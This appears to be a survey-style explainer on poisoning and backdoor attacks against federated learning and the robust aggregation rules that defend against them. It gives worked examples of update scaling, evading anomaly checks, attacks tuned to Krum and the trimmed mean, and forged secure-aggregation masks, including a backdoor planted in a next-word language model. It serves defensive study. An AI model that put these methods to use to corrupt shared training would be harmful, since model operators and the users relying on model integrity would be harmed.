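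The argument for ignoring adaptive data poisoning is that anyone who controls a phone well enough to read the model can usually replace the training program too. They would have good reason to, since *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reported that replacing the model greatly outperforms poisoning the data. Liu and colleagues consider data poisoning more practical because they see update poisoning as harder to carry out, easier to detect and too dependent on system permissions. But their own attacker may scale up updates before sending them, which an attacker who only poisons data cannot do.

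Remote attestation can prevent a device's owner from replacing the update unnoticed, even if the owner can read the model, because the device's hardware certifies to the server which program is running. The owner can still feed that program false data. *Flatee* (2021), a design for federated learning with trusted execution environments, still treats poisoned contributions as a threat. The owner can adapt the false data to the current model unless the hardware also hides the model, in which case only static poisoning remains.

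An attacker who can see the global model but corrupt only the training data is probably most realistic when the participants are organisations. A hospital may receive every version of the model and test it on its own patients, while an outside company maintains and audits the training software. An employee who can edit patient records but not the software can then see the model and poison the data, but can't directly change the updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider update poisoning unlikely between organisations because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. If they are right, a dishonest insider is more likely to poison data. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective in this setting, even against the plain mean, but they studied untargeted attacks by people who could not see the model. Their result is therefore weak evidence about an insider who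 adjusts a backdoor to each new version.

Ordinary users may also get feedback from the product itself. Someone who types on a phone keyboard sees the model's suggestions, and what they type next may become training data. They can query the model but can't see its parameters, and the released model may be weeks behind the one in training. For a small trigger, queries could still be enough. A square of 5 × 5 colour pixels contains 75 numbers. If an app displays the probability of each class, an attacker can query the original picture once, then change one number at a time, and learn from 76 queries how each number affects the result. Most apps reveal less, and the attacker would have to repeat the queries for many pictures and many versions of the trigger.

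Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument is therefore most convincing for the attacks they studied, in which someone takes over phones to lower a model's overall accuracy. It is much weaker for backdoors that insiders plant.

### Taking the feedback away

The server can remove the attacker's main advantage by making clients commit to their data before the first round. Each client sends a cryptographic hash of its dataset, a short value that changes if any example changes. In every round, a training program protected by trusted hardware checks that the data still match the hash. The attacker then can't adapt the data to the current model, so the attack becomes static. Proofs that a client trained on its committed data are meant to give the same assurance without trusted hardware.

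An attacker with a fixed dataset can still adapt to the current model if it can choose which part of the data to use. In the ten-client example, client ten could store both labels, −1 and 1, and train on whichever one suits the current model, which would make it as powerful as before. The program therefore has to use all of the data or pick examples with random numbers that the client does not control. The two labels then average 0 and the model settles at 0.45, as it did with the stuck sensor.

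A short delay would achieve much less. Suppose client ten must choose its label one round ahead, so it always bases its data on the previous model. The attacker can still hold the model within 0.03 of the target 0.4, compared with 0.015 without the delay. The delay would matter more if the model changed quickly or the server rarely chose the client.

A fixed dataset suits hospitals with archives better than keyboard apps, whose users produce new text every day. An operator could let phones commit to new data once a week, which would also let the attacker adapt to the global model only once a week. Even with a permanent commitment, an attacker could study last year's model and prepare a trigger for its successor. The results for A3FL suggest that such a trigger might last, since A3FL's own trigger stayed effective through 1,000 rounds in which the attacker changed nothing.

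Other defences limit what the false data can do. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping each client's data worked very well against flipped labels. A cap is less reassuring when the attacker chooses each picture for its gradient, because such an attack worked with 1% of the data in an experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues. Their results support rejecting unnatural inputs and using a training method that limits abrupt steps. Keeping the best earlier version of the model also reduced the damage, although this would not reveal a backdoor that leaves normal accuracy intact.

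Robust aggregation rules have had mixed results against these attacks. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, A3FL was the only attack to succeed on more than 80% of pictures containing the trigger when the server took the median of each parameter. Even without an attack, taking the median reduced the model's accuracy on normal pictures from 92.3% to 65.6%.

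## What does an attacker gain by replacing the update itself?

An update poisoner can make a client return any update they choose, even one that no dataset could have produced. An adaptive data poisoner has to search for data that make honest training produce an update close to the one they want.

Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function max(x, y), which gives the larger of two numbers. If x is larger, raising it slightly raises the result by the same amount. If y is larger, raising x slightly changes nothing. The gradient with respect to x is therefore always 1 or 0, and its average over any number of examples lies between 0 and 1, but an update poisoner can report −500. In the earlier one-number example, a data poisoner could match the update poisoner if the program accepted any label. Here even unlimited data would not help, because the function itself limits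 the gradient. Neural networks contain many functions of this kind, although other parts of a network can make the overall gradient large.

### Scaling an update so that it survives the average

Suppose the server takes the equally weighted mean of n updates, and an attacker wants the new global model to be w*. The attacker's client returns

Δ = n(w* − w)

The server divides this by n, so the new model is

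w_new = w* + (sum of the other clients' updates) / n

For example, if ten clients take part, the model is at 0.5 and the attacker wants to move it to 2, the attacker sends 10 × (2 − 0.5) = 15. If the other nine updates add up to −0.2, averaging all ten moves the model to 0.5 + (15 − 0.2) / 10 = 1.98.

To reach w* exactly, the attacker would have to know the other updates, as in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, which calls this attack model replacement, points out that the honest updates largely cancel near the end of training, so the attacker can ignore them and still get close to w*. The attacker still needs to know roughly how much to scale its own update. The factor is n if the server applies the mean in full, and larger if the server applies only part of it. An attacker who doesn't know the factor can raise it from round to round and test whether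 the backdoor works.

Attackers who collude can split the scaling among themselves. If f of them take part in a round with n clients, each needs to scale the desired change by only n/f. With 1,000 clients, a single attacker has to send 1,000 times the desired change, while ten attackers can each send 100 times.

### What the early attacks achieved

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) tested an attacker who controlled one client out of ten. The clients held similar sets of clothing pictures, and the attacker wanted the model to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. In each round, the corrupted client trained on the sandal with the false label and multiplied its update by ten. After three rounds, the global model gave the wrong label with high confidence, but it still became accurate on other pictures.

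A server that could inspect the updates would have detected this attack, because the corrupted client's model did much worse on test pictures than the global model and its update was at an unusual distance from the other clients' updates. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore had the client alternate between training on the false label and making its update look normal, and scale up only the part of the update that came from training on the false label. This version passed both checks in almost every round.

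*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* tested backdoors that need no added trigger. The CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with some unusual feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. After one corrupted client took part in a single round, the backdoor's success rate jumped to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on other pictures did not suffer. Training on false data without scaling up the resulting update had no effect in a single round.

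When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%. A second test used a next-word prediction model trained on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users. The attacker wanted it to complete a certain sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. Eight corrupted clients achieved this about half of the time. For a similar effect, data poisoning required 400 clients according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000, according to its results. Data poisoning therefore required somewhere between 50 and 250 times as many clients as update poisoning.

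These comparisons exaggerate what scaling adds, because the data poisoners did not adapt their data to the global model. A3FL, the adaptive attack described earlier, needed only one corrupted client and no scaling, although the attacker had 100 rounds and could choose the trigger.

In the word model, backdoors that relied on unusual sentences lasted longer because honest training rarely changed the parameters involved. Individual words accounted for 94% of the model's parameters, and a client changed only those for words in its own posts. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* also had the attacker train with a small learning rate, which kept the backdoored model close to the current one. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) nevertheless considers model replacement less realistic than building up a backdoor over many rounds.

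### What a limit on length prevents

The attack's weakness is the size of the update. Suppose the server clips every update to a maximum length of τ. The server then divides each update by n, so one client contributes a change of length at most

τ/n

per round. Over T rounds, f corrupted clients can contribute at most Tfτ/n in total. With 100 clients and τ = 1, a single attacker needs at least 50 rounds to move the model by 0.5, and honest training works against the attack all the while.

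In the example with ten clients and one number, the update poisoner held the model at −5 by returning the gradient 49.5. If the server clips gradients at 1, the nine honest gradients balance the false one when 9(w − 0.5) = −1, so the model settles at 0.39. A static poisoner with the label −1 gets the same result, because the server clips that client's gradient to 1 as well. Clipping therefore removes the update poisoner's entire advantage when the model has a single parameter. In a model with many parameters, an update poisoner can still choose any direction for its update, while a data poisoner can choose only directions that some data would produce.

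The limit does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In a test by Shejwalkar and colleagues with 1,000 clients and no attack, a model trained on CIFAR-10 reached 86.6% accuracy both with the plain mean and with clipping.

An attacker who knows the limit can train a backdoored model and then scale its update to just below τ. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* also describes a way to evade other checks. The attacker trains the client's model to minimise

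α × (loss on normal and backdoor examples) + (1 − α) × (how unusual the model looks)

where α sets how much the attacker values the backdoor over staying hidden. The attacker needs to know how the server measures "unusual".

### Updates hidden among honest ones

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do serious damage without sending any unusual value. For each parameter, every corrupted client sends μ + zσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' values and z is small enough that some honest clients' values are even further from the mean. Bouaziz and colleagues later imitated this "little is enough" attack with pictures.

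Suppose 24 of 50 clients are corrupted. To control the median, they need two honest clients whose values lie beyond theirs, because together these make a majority of 26. Baruch and colleagues treat this as two clients out of 50, or 4%, and read z = 1.75 from a table of the normal distribution. This value is slightly too large, because the two must come from the 26 honest clients. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of poisoning attacks, gives a formula that counts only honest clients, which yields z = 1.43.

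The attack also gets past rules that compare whole updates. Suppose the model has d parameters and honest updates vary independently, with standard deviation σ in each parameter. Two honest updates are then about σ√(2d) apart, while the false update is about σ√(d(1 + z²)) from each honest one. With z = 0.5, the false update is 21% closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. In a model with a million parameters, it is still 500σ from their average. Honest updates are twice as far from the average, but their deviations point in different directions and mostly cancel. *Cronus* (2019) likewise attributes the attack's success to the large number of parameters.

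Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients that held similar data. Without an attack, accuracy was 59.6%. To lower accuracy, a fifth of the clients shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. To plant a backdoor, 12 clients kept their shifts within 0.2 standard deviations. Krum adopts the single update closest to its neighbours. Bulyan uses Krum to select updates, then takes their trimmed mean.

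| Aggregation rule | Relative fall in accuracy | Success rate of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The mean did best because the honest clients dilute a small shift. If 24% of the clients shift a parameter by 1.5σ, the mean moves by only 0.36σ. Krum did worst because it can adopt the false update as the whole result. But the mean is safe only while the false updates stay small. A stronger version of the backdoor attack, on handwritten digits, succeeded every time against the mean. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know which rule the server uses could have one corrupted client send a huge update, in case the server takes the mean, and the rest send the hidden update.

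The attacker needs to know only the mean and spread of the honest updates, and can estimate both by training honestly on the corrupted clients' own data. These estimates are good when all clients hold similar data. More varied data makes them less accurate, but it also spreads out the honest updates, so the attacker can submit updates further from the mean without standing out.

The least noticeable attack is to copy an honest client's update. In the example with five hospitals, a corrupted hospital that repeats the children's hospital's value of 40 gives that value twice its proper weight. The server cannot reject the copy as abnormal, because an honest client sent the same update. The attacker must see the original update first, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

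### Updates fitted to a known rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can search for the most harmful update it will accept. Fang and colleagues did this for several rules in 2020. Their attack on Krum, as described in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), pushes the parameters against the direction of honest training and searches for an update that Krum still selects. The other corrupted clients send nearly the same update so that the selected one has close neighbours.

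Their attack on the trimmed mean is simpler. Suppose five honest clients send 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and a corrupted client sends 20. The rule drops the 20, but it also drops the 8 and keeps the 12, so the result is 10.5 instead of 10. The result would be the same if the corrupted client sent 1,000. In the full attack, the corrupted clients set each value three to four standard deviations from the mean, which they estimate from their own updates.

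Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) developed attacks that can work without knowledge of the aggregation rule. Their Min-Max attack starts at the average honest update and moves as far as possible in a harmful direction, while staying no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the idealised case above, this allows a shift of about one standard deviation in every parameter. A related attack, Min-Sum, limits the sum of the squared distances to the honest updates instead. The attacker has to know the honest updates or estimate them from those of the corrupted clients. An attacker who also knows the rule can test directly how far it lets the update move.

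Another attack exploits the fact that many robust rules guarantee a result close to the honest average, but not one that points in the same direction. If the honest average of a gradient is 0.1 and the rule guarantees a result within 0.3 of it, the result may be −0.2, which moves the model the wrong way. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker sends a negative multiple of the sum of the honest gradients, which requires knowing those gradients. This weakness matters most late in training, when honest gradients are small on average but still differ from client to client.

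### Pushing in the same direction every round

An attack can look effective in each round and still achieve little overall if its changes cancel out. Suppose an attacker moves a parameter by 0.01 in each of 100 rounds. The parameter typically ends up about 0.1 from where it started if the direction is random each time, but 1 away if the direction stays the same. Training by the honest clients would undo part of the change in both cases.

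PoisonedFL, a 2025 attack that Mouri and colleagues used for comparison, pushes the global model in the same direction throughout training. An earlier attack, MPAF, chooses a bad model w′ in advance and sends λ(w′ − w) in every round, where w is the current global model and λ is a large positive number. Both attacks use fake clients registered by the attacker, who needs to know only the global models that the server sends out, not the honest updates or the aggregation rule.

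With 20% fake clients, PoisonedFL reduced the accuracy of a handwritten-digit recognition model by 84 percentage points when the server combined updates with the mean, by 14 with the trimmed mean and by 5 with Multi-Krum. Mouri and colleagues add that the attack depends heavily on its settings and works less well when the clients are organisations than when they are phones.

### Corrupted clients that never communicate

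Most of the attacks described so far assume that one person coordinates the corrupted clients during training. Mouri and colleagues consider this impractical, because controlling 20% of a million phones means sending instructions to 200,000 devices at the right time, and firewalls may detect the traffic. Their attack, XFED, works without any such communication. In their scenario, malware infects phones and alters each phone's update when it joins a training round. One person wrote all the copies of the malware for the same goal, so they don't work against each other, unlike the two poisoners with different targets in the earlier example.

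Each corrupted client knows only its own data, the training program and the global models it has received. It first trains honestly. It then moves its trained parameters φ a distance μ towards zero:

φ′ = φ − μ φ / ‖φ‖

Here ‖φ‖ is the length of φ, so the attack shrinks every parameter by the same percentage. To avoid standing out, the client bases μ on recent changes in the global model. Suppose one parameter changed by 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 in the last five rounds. The median change is 0.03, and the median distance from it is 0.01. The client adds four times this distance to the median, which gives 0.07. It does the same for every other parameter and sets μ to the length of the resulting vector.

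The table shows how many percentage points this lowered accuracy by when 20% of the clients were corrupted. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Purchase contains shopping records. Without an attack, accuracy was about 95% on MNIST, 74% on Purchase and between 80% and 87% on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean) | 81.4 | 67.5 | 76.5 |
| Median | 12.2 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
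| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 43.4 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 17.5 | 21.9 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 68.0 | 28.4 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 68.3 | 29.9 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 52.9 | 67.5 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 56.0 | 53.6 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

Clipped clustering, SignGuard, FreqFed and FLAME, which try to detect and exclude bad clients, did hardly better than no defence on MNIST. Mouri and colleagues explain that such defences accept or reject a whole update, so an update that doesn't look like an outlier keeps its full effect. The median and the trimmed mean still cut off some of that update's values. FLTrust resisted the attacks best, but when most of its clean examples for the Purchase dataset came from a single class, accuracy fell by about 12 points even without an attack.

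XFED usually did more damage than attacks that had more information, although the attack by Fang and colleagues sometimes did more against the aggregation rules it was designed to defeat. Mouri and colleagues believe they are the first to study update poisoning without collusion. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) had already examined backdoor attackers who do not cooperate, so the claim may hold only for untargeted attacks.

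The attack is less practical on phones than it first appears. Each client calculates μ by comparing successive global models, so a phone that trains only once cannot calculate it. In the simulation with 10,000 clients and 500 rounds, the server chose each client about five times on average, but Mouri and colleagues assume that corrupted clients see the global model in every round. The 20% share of corrupted clients is also far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, although XFED defeated several of the defences on MNIST with 5%.

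### Can a server look for similar updates?

Corrupted clients that follow a common plan often send identical or nearly identical updates. FoolsGold compares the directions of clients' updates across rounds and reduces the weight of those that are unusually alike, on the assumption that honest clients have more varied data. Its results against the XFED attack varied widely. XFED lowered accuracy by 56 points on Purchase but by only 7 on a dataset of phone movements, where each client held one person's recordings.

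XFED's corrupted clients send different updates because each trains on its own data, but those updates may still be similar. The corrupted clients all start from the same global model and shrink its parameters by almost the same percentage, so their updates point in nearly the same direction even though the clients don't communicate. Whether a similarity check detects this depends on how alike the honest updates are. If all clients hold similar data, the honest updates are also similar, and the check may reduce the weight of honest clients instead. This could explain why FoolsGold did so well on the phone-movement data, the only data in the main tests that naturally differed between clients, but it also did well on some evenly divided datasets.

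An attacker can weaken the signal further by adding a little random noise to each update, as Mouri and colleagues suggest. Similarity checks are therefore most useful against attackers who send copies, such as someone running the same program on a thousand fake phones. FLTrust does not compare clients with one another, so similarity among the corrupted ones does not affect it.

### Falsifying the sum

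All these attackers put a false update into an aggregation that otherwise works as intended. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* explicitly assumes that the attacker doesn't control how the server combines the updates. A client that also deviates from a secure aggregation protocol can make the sum itself wrong.

In the earlier example of secure aggregation, A, B and C held 5, 7 and 9, and their masked messages of 47, 22 and 52 gave the correct sum of 21. Suppose the software that applies the masks also limits every value to 10. If C controls its training program but not the masking software, it can submit at most 10, which raises the sum to 22. If C also controls the masking, it can submit its true value of 9 but subtract 37 instead of the agreed mask of 45. Its message is then 9 − 12 − 37 = −40, which wraps round to 60. The three messages total 129, which wraps round to 29, as if C had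 submitted 17.

The server cannot detect that C broke the limit, because 29 is a possible sum of three values up to 10. If C instead chose its false mask at random, the sum would be random and the round would be lost. The bound of τ/n fails in the same way, since a client can clip its update correctly and then use a false mask to add a change of any length.

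## How much corruption can the server's aggregation rule tolerate?

No aggregation rule that relies on the updates alone works in general once corrupted clients hold half of the weight. Suppose five clients return 0 and the other five return 1. The right answer is 0 if the first five are honest and 1 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so its answer is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. If attackers send a million instead of 1, that minimum error grows to half a million. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) points out that no learning algorithm can guarantee any limit on its error when half or more of the clients are corrupted.

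Without evidence beyond the clients' updates, an aggregation rule can at best limit the error, and only while most clients are honest. A server with other evidence can do without an honest majority. FLTrust, for example, compares the clients' updates with one that the server computes from its own clean data.

### Norm bounding, medians and Krum

**Norm bounding** clips each update as described earlier, then takes the mean. With a limit of 1, for example, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The method assumes only that honest updates rarely exceed the limit, so they may point in very different directions. However, an attacker keeps some influence even when all honest clients agree. If nine clients send 0.1 and the tenth sends 1, the mean is 0.19, whereas the median is 0.1. As honest updates shrink late in training, a fixed limit also becomes looser relative to them.

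The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value of each parameter separately. It assumes the honest values of each parameter lie close together and are spread roughly evenly around their mean. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), even though every client sent a nonzero update. Similarly, if fewer than half of the clients training a language model use a certain word, the median may never change the parameters for that word.

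For each parameter, the **trimmed mean** drops the highest and lowest share β of the clients' values and averages the rest. It uses more of the honest clients' values than the median does, but the operator must choose a β at least as large as the share of corrupted clients. With ten clients and β = 0.1, the rule drops one value at each end, so if two clients both send a million, one of those values stays in the average.

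**Krum** treats each update as a whole. It assumes that at most f of the n clients are corrupted, where n is greater than 2f + 2. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it, and the server adopts the update with the lowest score. If four honest clients send 9, 10, 11 and 13, a corrupted client sends 1,000, and f is 1, each score uses the two nearest updates. The scores are 5, 2, 5, 13 and almost two million, so Krum adopts 10. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 4 it returns 10.75, the average of the honest updates.

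Krum's assumption is the most demanding of these, because a single client's update has to represent everyone's. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) notes that the original analysis of Krum overlooked how selection affects random error. An honest client's random error averages out to zero, but Krum chooses an update by comparing all of them, so the errors of the chosen updates may not average out.

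The same paper proves a guarantee for Krum after bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates into small groups and averages each group. The averages differ less from one another than the individual updates do, but one corrupted client can corrupt its group's average. With 20 clients, two of them corrupted, and groups of two, up to two of the ten averages can be corrupted, which doubles the corrupted share from 10% to 20%. The proof requires the share of corrupted averages to stay below a quarter.

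### The geometric median

The geometric median extends the median to lists of numbers without treating each parameter separately. For updates w₁ to wₘ with weights α₁ to αₘ that add up to 1, it is the point z that minimises

g(z) = α₁‖z − w₁‖ + α₂‖z − w₂‖ + … + αₘ‖z − wₘ‖

This is the weighted average distance from z to the updates. Minimizing it for a single parameter gives the ordinary median. In the example with (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), minimizing it gives one third for each parameter, as the mean does.

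The mean minimises the average squared distance to the clients' updates, so a client pulls the result towards its own update more strongly the further away that update is. If the server minimises the average distance without squaring it, each client's pull equals its weight at any distance. A corrupted client then can't pull harder by sending a more extreme update, and as long as honest clients hold more than half of the weight, corrupted clients can't move the result arbitrarily far from the honest updates.

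A short calculation turns this into a bound. Let θ be the corrupted share of the weight in a round. Take any reference point, such as the ideal parameters, let R be its distance to the furthest honest update, and let D be its distance to the geometric median. Moving from the reference point to the geometric median increases the distance to each honest update by at least D − 2R and reduces the distance to each corrupted one by at most D. Since the geometric median has the smallest average distance, (1 − θ)(D − 2R) − θD cannot be positive, and therefore

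D ≤ 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) × R

The factor is 2.25 when 10% of the weight is corrupted, 3 at 25% and 6 at 40%. At 49% it is 51, so a rule that formally tolerates any share below one half may give little protection near that limit. The factor describes the worst case, and it is useful only when R is small, which requires honest clients to agree fairly closely.

### Computing it with three averages

The geometric median has no simple formula. Pillutla and colleagues approximate it with a smoothed version of a method that Weiszfeld published in 1937. Each repetition has three steps:

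1. The server sends its current estimate z to the clients.
2. Client k calculates the weight βₖ = αₖ / max(ν, ‖z − wₖ‖), where ν is a tiny number, 10⁻⁶ in their experiments, that prevents division by zero.
3. The clients and the server compute the average of the updates with these new weights, using secure aggregation. The result is the next z.

The further an update lies from the estimate, the less weight it gets. Suppose five equally weighted clients return 1,000, 9, 10, 11 and 12, where the 1,000 is corrupted, and the estimate starts at the current global model, which is 8. Three successive weighted averages move the estimate to 10.40, 10.58 and 10.76. The exact median is 11, the average of the honest clients is 10.5, and the plain mean of all five is 208.4. The corrupted client has only about 0.05% of the weight in the first average, compared with 20% in the plain mean. A bad starting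 point has little lasting effect, since three averages bring an estimate that starts at 208.4 down to 14.4.

Pillutla and colleagues prove that every step improves the smoothed objective, but their general bound on the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of steps, which would not by itself justify stopping after three. In their experiments, the method came very close to the solution within three to five steps. Fewer steps made training faster when there was little corruption, and more steps helped when there was a lot, so they settled on three. Each round then needs three secure averages instead of one, which triples the communication.

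### What the convergence theorem covers

The bound above concerns one round. Pillutla and colleagues also prove that training as a whole converges when the corruption level ρ is below one half and each round includes enough clients. The theorem covers a narrow case:

- All honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.
- The model is a weighted sum of fixed features, trained by least squares, and it can represent the true relationship apart from random noise.
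- The server computes the geometric median exactly, not with three averages.

This case excludes neural networks in which every layer is trained and hospitals with different patient populations. The theorem can also require many rounds. With a quarter of the clients corrupted and 3.3 million rounds, it needs about 700 clients per round to hold with 99% probability. If clients take the same number of local steps every round, part of the error never disappears. The theorem removes this error by doubling the number of local steps each round, which soon becomes impractical on a phone.

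Sampling more clients per round makes a bad draw less likely but does not improve the accuracy that the theorem guarantees. Pillutla and colleagues suggest using the extra clients to reduce noise, by averaging updates within groups of clients and taking the geometric median of the averages. As with bucketing, each corrupted client then spoils its group's average.

### Tests on handwriting and Shakespeare

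The experiments tested cases outside the theorem, since the clients' data differed and two of the three models were neural networks. For the EMNIST dataset, each of 1,000 clients held one person's handwritten letters and digits, and the team trained a linear model and a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images. For the Shakespeare dataset, each of 628 clients held one role's lines, and the team trained a recurrent network, which reads text in sequence, to predict the next character from the previous 20.

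The corrupted clients used the two attacks described earlier, either training on negatives of their images or returning parameters that reversed the round's average. On the Shakespeare dataset, the data poisoners reversed their text instead. The corruption level went up to 25%.

Under data poisoning, the geometric median clearly helped the linear model but made little difference to the two neural networks. In the paper's supplement, plain averaging did better on the convolutional network, although the geometric median runs had not converged when they reached the communication limit. With little or no corruption, both rules needed about the same number of rounds, but the geometric median needed three times as much communication.

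The rules differed much more under update poisoning. Plain averaging diverged (the model got worse without limit) in every case except Shakespeare at 1% corruption, where only about one round in twenty included a corrupted client. The geometric median converged even at 25%. However, Pillutla and colleagues designed the attack to ruin the mean, and they did not test updates that resemble honest ones, as in the "little is enough" attack.

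A few runs with the geometric median diverged when 25% of the weight was corrupted and only 10 or 50 clients took part per round, probably because some rounds happened to draw too many corrupted clients. If all clients have equal weight, at least half of ten randomly drawn clients are corrupted in about one round in 13. With 50 clients this happens in about one round in 8,000, but the chance of at least one such round in 2,000 is about 20%.

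### A common measure of robustness

The bounds for different rules are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions. Allouah and colleagues therefore introduced (f, κ)-robustness. Take any n updates x₁ to xₙ and any group S of n − f of them, which might be the honest ones. Let x̄ be the group's average and V its variance, the average squared distance of its members from x̄. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

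‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κV

for every such choice. The number κ therefore measures how far the rule can stray from the honest average, relative to how much honest clients disagree. For the mean, no finite κ works. Norm bounding with a fixed limit fails the test too, because an attacker can shift its result even when V is zero.

No rule can make κ smaller than f/(n − 2f). Suppose eight clients send 0 and two send 1, with f = 2. If the eight are honest, V is 0 and the rule has to return 0. But the honest clients could instead be the two that sent 1 and six of the others. The honest average is then 0.25 and V is 0.1875. The rule still returns 0 because its inputs are the same, so its squared error is 0.0625. κ must therefore be at least 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3, which equals f/(n − 2f).

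The table gives the values of κ that Allouah and colleagues derived at three corrupted shares. These values leave out constant factors, so small differences between rules mean little.

| Rule | κ | 10% | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.13 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.14 | 0.75 | 6 |
| Krum | 1 + f/(n − 2f) | 1.13 | 1.5 | 3 |
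| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 1.27 | 2.25 | 9 |
| Geometric median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 1.27 | 2.25 | 9 |

As corruption becomes rare, κ falls towards zero for the trimmed mean but stays near 1 for the others. A median can differ from the mean even when every client is honest, as with the children's hospital.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) tighten some of these figures in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They define κ as the smallest value that works and show that bounds previously described as tight are not. They also give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although it had been more popular than Krum in practice for years. With 100 clients, 10 of them corrupted, their formulas put κ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it averages 90 updates.

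The choice of V also matters because V adds up the variation in all parameters. In a model with a million parameters, even a small κ can therefore permit a large total error, which the "little is enough" attack exploits. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that replaces V with the variance in the single direction in which honest updates vary most. If a million parameters vary independently and equally, this variance is a millionth of V. A rule called SMEA meets the stricter definition by averaging the group of n − f updates whose variance, measured in this way, is smallest. Finding that group by brute force is impractical because with ten corrupted clients out of 100 there are about 17 trillion groups to compare.

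### The error that disagreement makes unavoidable

In the example with eight zeros and two ones, the honest average is either 0 or 0.25, depending on which clients are honest, so any estimate is off by at least 0.125 in one of the two cases. If the clients send the same values in every round, more rounds do not reduce this error. Heterogeneity therefore leaves an error that no aggregation rule can remove.

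Allouah and colleagues quantify it for training in which clients send full gradients. Let G² be an upper limit on V for the honest clients' gradients. After T rounds with an (f, κ)-robust rule, the squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' loss is at most

4κG² + 4L(ℓ₀ − ℓ*)/T

Here ℓ₀ is the initial loss, ℓ* is the lowest possible loss, and L limits how quickly the gradient changes with the parameters. Only the second term shrinks with more rounds. No algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)G². If honest clients all have the same gradient, G is zero and so is the unavoidable error.

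Since this limit is proportional to f/n, a κ that stays near 1 is too large when few clients are corrupted. Allouah and colleagues correct this with nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting the update itself. With the values 9, 10, 11, 13 and 1,000 and f = 1, each honest value becomes 10.75 and the bad one becomes 258.5. The median of the mixed values is 10.75, which equals the honest average, while the original median was 11. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing reduces κ to the order of f/n for the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and Krum.

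These guarantees hold whatever the corrupted clients send. But Peng and colleagues found that against an attacker who can only falsify labels, the plain mean can do better than robust rules if honest clients differ enough from one another.

### What secure aggregation rules out

Krum requires the distances between updates, medians and trimmed means require sorting the updates' values, and nearest-neighbour mixing requires finding each update's neighbours. A server that receives only the sum of the updates can't do any of these. Cryptographic techniques can in principle compute such functions on hidden inputs, but Pillutla and colleagues note that they are most efficient for linear functions such as the weighted mean.

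Norm bounding works with secure aggregation if every client shortens its own update before masking it. A data poisoner cannot avoid this step, but an update poisoner can skip it unless the protocol includes a cryptographic check on the update's size.

The geometric median can be computed from sums alone, but a corrupted client can defeat it by reporting a false weight βₖ during the protocol. In the example with the values 1,000, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the corrupted client's correct weight in the third average is about 0.001, while the honest clients' weights are between 0.6 and 2.4. If the corrupted client reports a weight of 10 instead, the result jumps from 10.76 to about 651.

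### The 2025 benchmark

Developers usually test a new defence against a few attacks of their own choosing, which makes results hard to compare. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour pictures (CIFAR-10). They used two training methods, one where clients send a gradient after each step and one where they make several local passes per round. They also divided the data both evenly and unevenly, for a total of 2,040 combinations. All clients, 20 or 50 depending on the training method, took part in every round, and the server had access to each update.

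Eight of the attacks are untargeted update poisoning. The benchmark groups the other seven as data poisoning, but only two of them, label flipping and a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger, change nothing except the data. The other five, including model replacement, also change the training or scale up the update. The two groups therefore differ more clearly in the attacker's goal than in their capabilities.

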